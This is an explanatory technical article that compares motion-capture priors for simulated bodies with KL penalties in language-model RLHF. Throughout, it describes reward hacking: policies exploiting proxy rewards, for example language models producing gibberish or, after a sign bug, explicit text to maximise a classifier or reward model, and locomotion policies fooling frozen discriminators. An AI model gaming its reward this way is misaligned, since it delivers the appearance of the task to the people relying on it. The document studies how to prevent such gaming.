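# Human motion priors in simulated locomotion and KL penalties in language model fine-tuning

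## What problem do motion priors and KL penalties both address?

Motion priors and KL penalties both address a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The score is rarely exactly what the program's designers want, and hard training on it tends to expose the differences. Animators and roboticists build motion priors from recordings of people or animals and use them to make simulated bodies move in a lifelike way. Developers of language models use KL penalties to keep a model's writing close to that of an earlier version, which learned from human text.

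### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a program in some situation takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new situation. The policy, here always a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training runs the policy many times, then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely and the rest become less likely.

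In *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), a system for animating physically simulated characters, the situation is a list of the positions, rotations and velocities of the body's parts. The action is a target angle for each joint, which the policy outputs thirty times a second and simulated motors turn into torques. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The reward often comes only when the text is complete.

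Designers want to maximize the true reward, but they have to train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that they write down or train a model to compute. For a simulated body, the proxy is usually a task reward, such as forward speed. Peng and colleagues note that simple objectives of this sort often produce lopsided gaits and needless limb movement. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes legged robots that learn to flail their limbs or slam their feet into the ground, partly because the simulator gets the physics of such movements wrong. The paper's own simulated quadruped, trained only to follow speed commands, moved by vibrating its feet. These policies do well on the task reward, but on a real robot the same movements could exceed what the motors can deliver or break the machine.

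Nobody can write a formula for good prose, so language models need a different kind of proxy. People compare several outputs and pick the best, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains on the reward model's output. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested this method in a fully controlled setting in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They replaced the human judges with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and rewarded a language model for continuing passages from books with text the classifier scored as positive. With nothing else in the reward, the model reached an average score that corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment, but its text was gibberish. A passage about a woman's love for a man and a passage about an exploded aircraft got the same continuation,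 which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, changed the words but left the text just as incoherent.

The two proxies fail in somewhat different ways. The reward measured the body's speed correctly but left out everything else the designers cared about. The classifier's score was wrong because strings like these are nothing like the reviews it had learned from. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar account of reward models in general. It says they have limited capacity and are trained on few comparisons, all from a narrow range of text, so it is unclear how far a policy can be optimized against one before its scores become useless.

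### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Work on language models often calls it overoptimisation, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) is a typical account: a policy exploits the imperfections of its reward model until the output becomes nonsense. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the recipe of comparisons, reward model and policy training.)

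Experimenters assume that nobody can compute the true reward, so they measure reward hacking against a stand-in that they withhold from training. In language model studies the stand-in is often a "gold" reward model, a setup that Gao and colleagues introduced. The gold model replaces the human annotators, and smaller proxy reward models learn from its preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are smaller to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture.

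*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tightens the informal definition of reward hacking in two places. Training on the true reward multiplied by minus one would lower the true reward, but this hardly counts as hacking, since that score was never a sensible proxy. The informal definition also doesn't specify how badly a policy must do to count as hacking. The paper addresses both problems by comparing against a fixed reference policy, which it calls the "base policy". A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking has happened if training on that proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

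In their traffic example, a few automated cars share a simulated road with many human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed qualifies as a proxy. When the policy is optimised hard for average speed, the correlation breaks down, and commutes end up worse than under the initial policy.

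This threshold is stricter than the informal usage. In language model experiments, the true reward often rises for a while before it drops. A policy whose true reward is past its peak but still above the reference policy's is hacking in the informal sense, but not yet in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. The informal sense is more convenient for reading training curves, though it makes reward hacking look more common.

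### Staying near a reference

One response is to repair the reward. Roboticists add penalties for behavior such as large torques, jerky actions and collisions. A hand-designed reward that Escontrela and colleagues use for comparison has 13 such style terms. Peng and colleagues considered this work demanding and its gains often modest. It also requires someone to have seen or foreseen each exploit.

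Anchoring keeps the flawed reward and adds a training term that rewards closeness to a reference distribution of behaviour. For a simulated body, the reference is motion capture data, which records poses over time. For a language model, it is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, either pretrained on a large body of human text or fine-tuned on human examples. Designers hope that most exploits look unlike anything in the reference, so that they can discourage exploits without listing them.

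These references are only loosely human-derived. Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of motion from a German Shepherd. A language model's reference policy is a network that approximates human writing, and Stiennon and colleagues point out that supervised training spreads probability over all the human examples, including the bad ones.

Anchoring needs a measure of closeness, and for language models the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ choosing among actions $a$, it is

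$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to each action. It is the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's, averaged over the actions the policy takes. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

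Suppose a policy has two options at some point, an exploit and an ordinary response. The reference gives the exploit a probability of 0.01 and the ordinary response 0.99. Training on a flawed reward raises the exploit to 0.5. The exploit contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.96, and the ordinary response contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or −0.34. The divergence is about 1.61 nats. Other end points, from the same reference, give:

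| Probability of the exploit after training | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 1.00 | 4.61 |

Small shifts toward the exploit add almost nothing to the KL divergence, and even complete reliance on it adds a finite amount. The divergence also depends heavily on how rare the exploit was under the reference. If the reference had given it a probability of 0.2, the move to 0.5 would produce a divergence of only 0.22 nats. The divergence would be infinite if the policy used an exploit that the reference never produces.

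The order of the two distributions also matters. Averaging over the reference's actions instead of the policy's gives 0.64 nats for the same move to 0.5. The version in the formula penalizes a policy for often doing what the reference rarely does, but penalizes it very little for dropping a rare behavior. A policy that gave up the exploit entirely would be only 0.01 nats from the reference.

A KL penalty reduces the reward by a weight β times the divergence, so it discourages divergence without forbidding it. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 when training a model to summarise news articles. At that weight, the move to 0.5 would incur a penalty of 0.16 units, and it would still increase the total reward if the exploit scored more than about 0.33 units above the ordinary response. They had scaled their reward model so that one unit was a standard deviation of its scores on the original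 model's text, which means a fairly modest error in the reward model could outweigh the penalty.

### Where the two lines of work began

Animators were imitating recorded motion well before deep reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues trace the idea to controllers for two-dimensional walkers in 2005 and 2007. In 2017, DeepLoco added an imitation term to a learned walker's reward, but only for a single armless biped. DeepMimic then made the approach general. It gave one reward for matching a reference clip and another for a task, such as walking in a chosen direction or throwing a ball at a target. It worked for a humanoid, a simulated Atlas robot, a dinosaur and a dragon, on movements as difficult as cartwheels and spinning kicks. The clips contain only poses, so the policy still had to learn which joint commands would reproduce them.

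Adversarial Motion Priors (2021) replaced DeepMimic's clip-by-clip tracking with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recorded movement from the policy's own. The discriminator's output becomes a style reward. Escontrela and colleagues later applied the method to a real four-legged robot. In animation, the complaint had mostly been that movement looked wrong, but once policies had to run on a physical robot, their exploiting the simulator became a problem in its own right.

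The language model work starts from KL control, in which a controller maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules rather than text. For the melodies, they trained a network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior, and then trained the network further on rules from music theory, which they described as an incomplete measure of a good tune. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. The versions that kept the prior stayed closer to the song data and still cut the share of notes in excessively repeated passages from 63% to almost nothing. Listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network.

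The molecule experiment went less smoothly. The model could collect reward by writing "N" (ammonia in the network's notation) over and over, or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added penalties against both. The final model produced more valid molecules than the original network, but it favoured simple, carbon-heavy ones, and its average on a standard index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They attributed this partly to carbon already being very common under the original network. The reference therefore did little to discourage this exploit, even in the paper that brought KL control to sequence models.

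Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to large pretrained language models and to rewards learned from human comparisons. In their style tasks, human judges rated only how positive or how descriptive a continuation was, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A coding error showed that the penalty could keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. The error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. Because the judges had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent prose.

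Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. They also trained policies with a range of penalty weights. People preferred the new summaries after light optimisation, but this preference faded with further optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Accounts differ on whom to credit for the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues, who cite a 2019 paper on dialogue by Jaques and others.

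The first of those reasons has no obvious counterpart in locomotion. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that pure reward maximisation would ruin a language model even if the reward were perfect, because the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. A robot can work well with only its best gait, but a language model that always writes the same sentence is useless. The KL penalty in language models therefore does more than guard against a bad reward, so evidence that it helps is not necessarily evidence that it stops reward hacking.

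A few researchers have come close to comparing the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues remark in passing that learned rewards in robotics fail much as theirs did. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the language model penalty with a constraint on the states a policy visits, which they enforce with a discriminator, as motion priors do. They test on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, none of which involves recorded motion. None of the works named here compares motion capture with the KL penalty directly, though somebody may have done so elsewhere. Such a comparison has to join two separate literatures and establish whether success in keeping simulated bodies from vibrating and flailing gives any reason to expect that staying close to human text will keep language models from exploiting their rewards.

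## How does motion-capture data constrain a simulated body?

Motion-capture recordings can constrain a simulated body through the reward or through the controller. Tracking rewards and adversarial motion priors give the policy more reward for lifelike movement. Latent-space controllers make the policy act through a network that has already learned to move like the recordings. The frozen generative priors that appeared in 2025 also work through the reward, but their training finishes before the policy starts to learn.

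Every method first requires fitting the recordings to a new body, a step called retargeting. In *Motion Priors Reimagined*, Zhang, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, on motion capture of animals. They took the positions of the animal's neck, pelvis and feet and solved for the joint angles that would put the robot's parts in matching places. The fit is never perfect because the robot has different proportions and joints, so the policy is trained to imitate movements that the robot may be physically unable to reproduce exactly.

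### Tracking a clip pose by pose

A tracking reward compares the body with one particular frame of one particular clip. The largest part of the comparison is usually about joint angles. For the ANYmal robot, which has 12 joints, that part of the reward was

$$1.4\,\exp\Big(-2\sum_{i=1}^{12}(q_i-q_i^{\text{ref}})^2\Big)$$

where $q_i$ is the current angle of joint $i$ and $q_i^{\text{ref}}$ is its angle in the clip. A perfect match earns 1.4. If every joint is off by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the reward falls to 1.10. At 0.3 radians it is 0.16, and at 0.5 it is practically zero. Three similar terms compare the trunk's speed, its rate of turning and its tilt with the clip, and together they are worth up to 3.6.

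The policy also needs an input that indicates which frame of the clip to match. DeepMimic, the 2018 animation system, used a phase variable, a number that runs from the start of the clip to the end. One number cannot synchronise many clips of different lengths and kinds, so later systems gave the policy the target pose and added a motion planner, a separate program that selects the next clip for the body to follow. The planner's choices then limit how well the body can perform a task.

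The reward vanishes a short distance from the clip, so a policy that starts in the wrong place may never find it. A policy learning a backflip from a standing start, for example, would almost never reach the upside-down poses where it could earn reward. DeepMimic therefore starts each episode from a state drawn at random from the recording, including mid-air states, a technique called reference state initialisation. It also ends episodes early, usually when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground, so a fallen character loses all the reward it could still have collected. It drops this rule for rolling and getting up, where ground contact is part of the movement.

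Trackers can apply a stricter rule and end an attempt as soon as the pose strays too far from the clip. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, retrained DeepMimic without this rule because the methods they were comparing it with could not use it. DeepMimic still did best on walking, running and crawling, but on a cartwheel its average position error was 0.243, against 0.043 for the two best methods that do not track. The error also varied widely between runs, since some settled on a different behaviour. Tracking therefore relies partly on ending bad attempts to keep the body's motion close to the clip.

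Tracking keeps the body's pose very close to the data at each moment, but it doesn't directly constrain forces. The reward for the ANYmal robot's tracking stage therefore still included seven hand-written penalties, for things such as high torques, hard foot contacts and jerky commands. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a policy that must copy a fixed set of clips overfits to the recording conditions and loses the style on other terrain. A body climbing stairs can't match an animal that walked on flat ground frame by frame.

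### Adversarial motion priors

An animator who wants a character to cross a room in the manner of some motion clips does not need it to follow any one of them. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) calls this manner a style and uses a discriminator to reward it, without a target frame, phase variable or planner.

Peng and colleagues adapted generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the discriminator receives pairs of a state and the action an expert took in it. Motion clips contain poses but no joint commands, so the researchers gave the discriminator pairs of consecutive states (transitions), each covering a thirtieth of a second. This constrains how the body moves from one instant to the next but leaves the order of movements over several seconds almost free.

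Before it reaches the discriminator, each state passes through a filter that keeps only these features:

- the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis
- the rotation of each joint
- the velocity of each joint
- the positions of the hands and feet.

All of these features are measured relative to the character's own position and heading. None of them describe the task, so the same recordings can be used to train a character to walk to a point or dribble a ball. The list also omits torques and contact forces, so the style reward can influence them only through their visible effects. Even a seemingly redundant feature can matter. Two consecutive poses already imply a velocity, but when Peng and colleagues removed the explicit joint velocities, a character that should have learned to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

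The discriminator $D$ outputs a score for each transition. Training pushes the score toward 1 for transitions from the recordings and toward −1 for transitions from the policy, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(D+1)^2\big]+\frac{w^{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over transitions either from the recordings or from the policy $\pi$, and $\nabla D$ is the slope of the score with respect to the features. The first two terms are a least-squares loss. The more common choice, a classification loss, flattens out once the discriminator is confident, and a policy that is far from the data then gets no hint about which way to move. The least-squares loss also has a known relation to a measure of distance between distributions, the χ² divergence.

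The third term is the gradient penalty, with a weight $w^{\text{gp}}$ of 10. If the score slopes upward at the recorded movements, the policy can raise its score by going past them, until the discriminator learns to lower the score there. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Penalizing the slope at recorded transitions flattens the score there, which removes the incentive to overshoot. In Peng and colleagues' tests of each component, the gradient penalty was the most important. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws.

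The discriminator's score then becomes a style reward between 0 and 1:

$$r^S=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

The meaning of the score follows from the loss. Leaving the gradient penalty aside, the best possible discriminator gives a transition the score $(p-q)/(p+q)$, where $p$ is how common the transition is in the recordings and $q$ is how common it is in the policy's behaviour. Some values:

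| How common the transition is | Score D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as common in the recordings | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Equally common in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 times as common in the policy's behaviour | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| 9 times as common in the policy's behaviour | −0.8 | 0.19 |
| Absent from the recordings | −1 | 0 |

The reward for a movement thus falls as the policy overuses it relative to the recordings. A policy that reproduced the recordings perfectly would earn 0.75 at every step, since the discriminator could not distinguish its movements from the recorded ones.

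The full reward adds the task reward $r^G$:

$$r=w^G r^G+w^S r^S$$

Peng and colleagues weighted the task and style rewards at 0.5 each for all their tasks, which allows a rough estimate of how strongly the prior constrains the policy. Suppose the task reward, like the style reward, runs from 0 to 1 at each step. A policy that matches the recordings gets a weighted style reward of 0.375. If it switches to a movement that the recordings never contain, it loses all of that, so the switch increases the total reward only if it raises the unweighted task reward by more than 0.75. This is impossible if lifelike movement already earns more than a quarter of the maximum task reward. A partial departure loses much less style reward, so a modest gain on the task could outweigh the loss. The estimate assumes an ideal discriminator, but a real one is a neural network that is always somewhat out of date.

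Training repeats the same cycle:

1. The policy controls the character for a batch of episodes, which start from states in the recordings and end early after a fall.
2. The discriminator scores every transition, and the program adds the resulting style reward to the task reward.
3. The program stores the episodes in a replay buffer, together with episodes from earlier cycles.
4. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of transitions from the recordings and from the buffer.
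5. The policy trains on the combined reward from the latest episodes.

The buffer keeps older episodes so that the discriminator does not overfit to the policy's most recent movements. Training one policy takes 100 to 300 million steps, or roughly 40 to 115 days of simulated movement at thirty steps a second.

An adversarial prior keeps a character's transitions close to the motion data as a whole, and it constrains the body less tightly than tracking does. When Peng and colleagues trained characters to imitate single clips with no other task, tracking matched the clip more closely for 18 of 20 motions. For walking, the average error was 1.8 centimetres with tracking and 3.0 with the adversarial prior. On a front flip, the adversarial character often shuffled forward instead, which kept it from falling. Tracking would have ended such an episode early, but the adversarial method has no target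 frame against which to detect the failure. Given many varied clips, a policy may also imitate only a few of them, a failure called mode collapse. However, the looser constraint allows a wider range of behaviour. A humanoid trained on separate clips of walking and punching, for example, learned to walk up to a target and hit it.

### Latent-space controllers

A latent-space controller has two levels, which its designers train one after the other. They first train a low-level policy to track the recordings. An encoder compresses the upcoming stretch of a clip into a short code, and the low-level policy turns the code and the body's current state into joint commands. The designers then freeze this policy, stop using the clips, and train a high-level policy to choose the codes. In the basic version, the high-level policy's only reward is the task reward.

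The arrangement works because most codes produce motion that looks like the recordings. It also speeds up learning, since even an untrained policy that picks codes at random will make the body walk, turn or crouch, while random joint commands would make it twitch and fall. Peng and colleagues found that such a controller learned tasks in fewer steps than their adversarial prior, although pretraining the controller had already taken 300 million steps.

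This method can fail because the low-level policy only learned to handle the codes that the encoder gave it during pretraining. The high-level policy can output any code, and it will learn to output unfamiliar ones if they earn more task reward. The resulting movement is unpredictable, and nothing in the reward discourages unnatural movement, which Peng and colleagues saw in their comparison. An earlier team had added a loss to keep the high-level policy's codes similar to those from pretraining. Peng and colleagues object that this loss constrains the codes and not the movement, so the movement can still be unnatural.

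*Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) constrains the high-level policy's choice of codes in two ways. It replaces the continuous code with a fixed list of tens to hundreds of codes, so the policy cannot choose an unfamiliar one. A familiar code can still be wrong for the situation, so a prior network also learns to predict, from the body's current state, which codes the encoder would be likely to use. The high-level policy is then trained with a KL penalty for departing from this prior.

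They changed the prior before using it. Their data for a sword-and-shield character, about 26 minutes in total, included many more ordinary steps than agile moves, so a prior that matched the data would almost never have produced the agile moves. They continued training the prior with a reward that was larger for states it had visited less often, and zero for states that resembled no recorded frame. The resulting prior covers the recorded movements more evenly than the data does. The high-level policy must therefore stay near a reference that partly reflects a choice about which recorded behaviours should be common.

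Tighter control through the codes causes trouble when the recordings lack something the task needs. The ANYmal robot had learned only from animals on flat ground, and its makers wanted it to climb stairs. Zhang and colleagues let the high-level policy output a code of 16 numbers for the frozen low-level policy and a correction to the target angle of each of the 12 joints. They left the codes unpenalized and added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared corrections. The weight of this penalty set how closely the robot kept to the animal gait.

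They trained six versions with weights from 0 to 100. With weights above 10, the robot climbed high steps and steep slopes less well. Below 0.001, it climbed well, but the corrections grew until its gait no longer followed the animal data, even on flat ground. The version whose reward they list in full used 0.1. They also report that the high-level policy tended to settle on one gait and handle everything else with corrections, leaving most of the recorded motions unused.

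A latent-space controller therefore keeps movement near the data only indirectly. The frozen low-level policy limits which movements are easy to produce, and keeping movement closer to the data requires an added penalty. This penalty applies to the codes in Zhu and colleagues' boxing and sword-fighting characters and to the joint corrections in the ANYmal robot.

### Frozen generative priors

An adversarial prior is tied to the policy it was trained with, so training a new policy normally requires keeping the recordings and training a new discriminator. Mu and colleagues tested whether the old discriminator could be reused instead. They trained a policy and a discriminator together on the task of reaching a target location in one of twelve styles, such as "zombie" or "high knees". They then froze the discriminator and used it to train a new policy on the same task. To check whether the new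 policy moved in the intended style, they used a separate classifier.

The classifier recognised the style 96% of the time on average when the discriminator kept training, and 21% of the time when the discriminator was frozen. For one style, the new policy did as well at the task as before (0.871 against 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the classifier never recognised the style. The frozen discriminator also became worse at separating the policy's movements from recorded ones as training went on. Mu and colleagues conclude that the policy was exploiting the discriminator's errors, which is reward hacking with the motion prior as the proxy.

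The failure occurs because a discriminator is trained only on recorded movement and its own policy's movement, so its scores for other movements are arbitrary. This does little lasting harm while the discriminator keeps training. When the policy finds a movement with an undeserved high score, the movement enters the replay buffer and the next updates lower the score. Freezing the discriminator stops these corrections, so a prior that will be frozen has to give sensible scores to movements that were not in its training data.

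The Score-Matching Motion Prior (SMP), the method that Mu and colleagues propose, tries to achieve this with a diffusion model. Training such a model means adding random noise to recorded clips, here ten frames long, and teaching a network to predict the noise. To score a simulated movement, the program adds noise to it in the same way and asks the frozen network for its prediction. If the movement resembles the recordings, the prediction is accurate. If it does not, the network predicts noise that would lead back to a recorded kind of movement, and the prediction is off. The reward shrinks with the error:

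$$r^{\text{smp}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{w_s}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\lVert\hat\epsilon_i-\epsilon_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise the program added at noise level $i$, $\hat\epsilon_i$ is the network's prediction of it, $K$ is the set of levels the program uses, $|K|$ is the number of levels in it, and $w_s$ sets how quickly the reward falls.

The noise lets the model handle unfamiliar input. With enough noise, any movement looks like the noisy clips the network trained on, so its predictions stay reliable, but fine detail is hidden. With little noise, the network can detect a slight jitter, but its predictions are unreliable for movements far from the data. SMP therefore averages over three noise levels (8, 15 and 22 on a scale of 50). Earlier methods of this type picked one level at random each time, which made the reward erratic. When Mu and colleagues scored the same clip 1,024 times,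 the variance was 1.14 with one random level and about 0.00001 with the three fixed levels.

The same frozen network also generates the starting states, so policy training needs no recordings. One network, trained on 20 hours of motion in 100 styles, was used for every style in the test. Its average style accuracy equalled that of the adversarial prior with a separate discriminator for each style, but its accuracy on skipping was only 65% and varied widely between runs.

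A frozen prior also gives a movement the same reward however often the policy repeats it. A discriminator that trains alongside the policy lowers its score for any movement the policy overuses, as the formula for the ideal score implies. Freezing makes the reward steadier, which Mu and colleagues think may explain why their policies usually needed fewer training steps, but it removes one pressure toward variety. Neither kind of prior guarantees variety, since Mu and colleagues also report mode collapse, particularly with large datasets.

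SMP balances the task reward and the motion reward differently depending on the task. For steering, both had a weight of 0.5, as in AMP. The task and motion weights were 0.2 and 0.8 for getting up from the ground, and 0.6 and 1.2 for dodging a ball. For carrying a box, Mu and colleagues capped the motion reward at the current task reward or 0.3, whichever was higher. Recordings of people handling objects contain small contact errors, so without the cap a policy might copy the movement closely but fail to lift the box.

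Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, also froze a generative model, but they used it to bring back tracking. Their network learned, from about 16 minutes of recorded human walking, to predict the next pose from the current one. A second network steers the predictions so that the generated walk follows the user's speed command. While the policy trains, the frozen generator produces a target pose at every step. The policy receives this pose as an input and earns two rewards for matching it:

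$$r_{\text{dof}}=e^{-0.7\lVert q-q_{\text{ref}}\rVert}\qquad r_{\text{keypos}}=e^{-0.7\lVert p-p_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

where $q$ stands for the joint angles, $p$ for the positions of key points such as wrists and ankles, and the subscript "ref" marks the generator's values. The generator does the job of the motion planner in older tracking systems, and its target already agrees with the command, so the task and the reference seldom pull in different directions.

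The joint-angle reward constrains the humanoid's pose less tightly than the ANYmal robot's. With all 21 of the humanoid's joints off by 0.3 radians, the reward is still 38% of its maximum, compared with about 12% for the four-legged robot. The two matching rewards add up to at most 2, while those for following the speed and turning commands add up to 5.5. Zhang and colleagues also kept 13 hand-written terms for torques, collisions, foot timing and similar factors, so they still had to design a reward even with the prior.

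They criticise AMP's style reward as a single ambiguous number that gives the policy little information about what to fix. Their own reward is also a single number, but the policy can compare its pose with the target joint by joint. On one measure of how far the robot's joint angles lie from the human data, their method scored 0.93 and the best adversarial baseline scored 2.09. The adversarial baselines combined discriminators with reward designs from other teams, so differences other than the choice of prior may contribute to the gap.

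Both teams moved their policies from simulation to a physical humanoid. Zhang and colleagues used NAVIAI, a 1.65-metre, 60-kilogram robot. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Mu and colleagues report training a walking controller with SMP entirely in simulation and then running it on a Unitree G1. The robot adjusted its stride when pushed, without a planner or hand-written recovery rules. Its sensors could not measure the full state available in simulation, so the policy acted on 67 sensor readings, while the frozen prior scored the simulated body's full movement during training. Two robots are too few to show that frozen priors have replaced the older methods in humanoid work, and Mu and colleagues still describe AMP as widely used.

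## How does a KL penalty hold a language model near its reference policy?

While motion priors compare a movement with recordings, a KL penalty compares two language models. For each answer the policy writes, the frozen reference policy computes its own probability of writing that answer. Training then deducts reward from answers that are much more likely under the policy than under the reference.

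### Measuring the divergence token by token

For a given prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ is a complete answer from the policy, $r(y)$ is its proxy reward, and β is the price of divergence, in units of reward per nat. The divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit inside one average. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the objective this way in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*:

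$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, but a language model gives a probability for each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of these. The log-ratio for the answer is therefore a sum over its tokens:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\big[\ln\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

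where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The policy writes an answer, both networks process it, and the program subtracts one log-probability from the other at each token. The average over many answers estimates the divergence. Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer, while the program can spread the penalty over the tokens.

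The reference model needs no training, but it has to process every answer the policy generates, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as compute-intensive at scale.

Estimates from single tokens are noisy. In the earlier example, the policy uses an exploit half the time and the reference would use it 1% of the time. The log-ratio is 3.91 when the policy picks the exploit and −0.68 when it picks the ordinary response, and the average of the two is the true divergence, 1.61 nats. Many recent systems use another estimate, $\rho-\ln\rho-1$, where $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token. In the example it gives 2.93 and 0.30, which have the same average but lie closer together, and it can never be negative.

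This estimate is part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The answers come from a slightly older copy of the policy, but the estimate assumes they come from the current one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the resulting training signal does not, in general, match the intended objective.

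The mismatch can be large for tokens that the current policy now rarely samples. Suppose the older copy gave a token a probability of 0.1, the current policy gives it 0.001, and the reference gives it 0.5. The estimate for this token is about 493, because the reference probability is divided by the much smaller current one. Multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the current probability to the older one, here 0.001/0.1, corrects the mismatch and brings the estimate down to about 4.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses this correction.

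Systems also differ in where they apply the penalty. In the older recipe for learning from human feedback, the program subtracts it from each answer's reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that developers of reasoning models prefer to put the penalty in the loss because they do not want to penalise long answers. The log-ratios add up over an answer, so a long answer would lose more reward than a short one, even if both departed from the reference by the same amount at each token.

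### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\,[\ln\pi^*(y)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\ln Z]$. Put this into the objective, and the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

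The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. (The exponential comes from the KL divergence, and a penalty based on the χ² divergence would lead to a different formula.)

The best policy under the penalty multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the odds between them stay the same as in the reference, which is how the penalty keeps a model from collapsing onto one sentence. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward, although real language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability.

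Training can only approach this policy. The model repeatedly samples answers, receives their penalised rewards and updates. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, nobody computes this policy by enumerating answers.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which revises a belief in light of evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the revised belief, or posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, the factor $e^{r}$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the distribution of texts that the reference policy would write, given that they are inoffensive. A smaller β counts the same evidence several times. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each found the text inoffensive.

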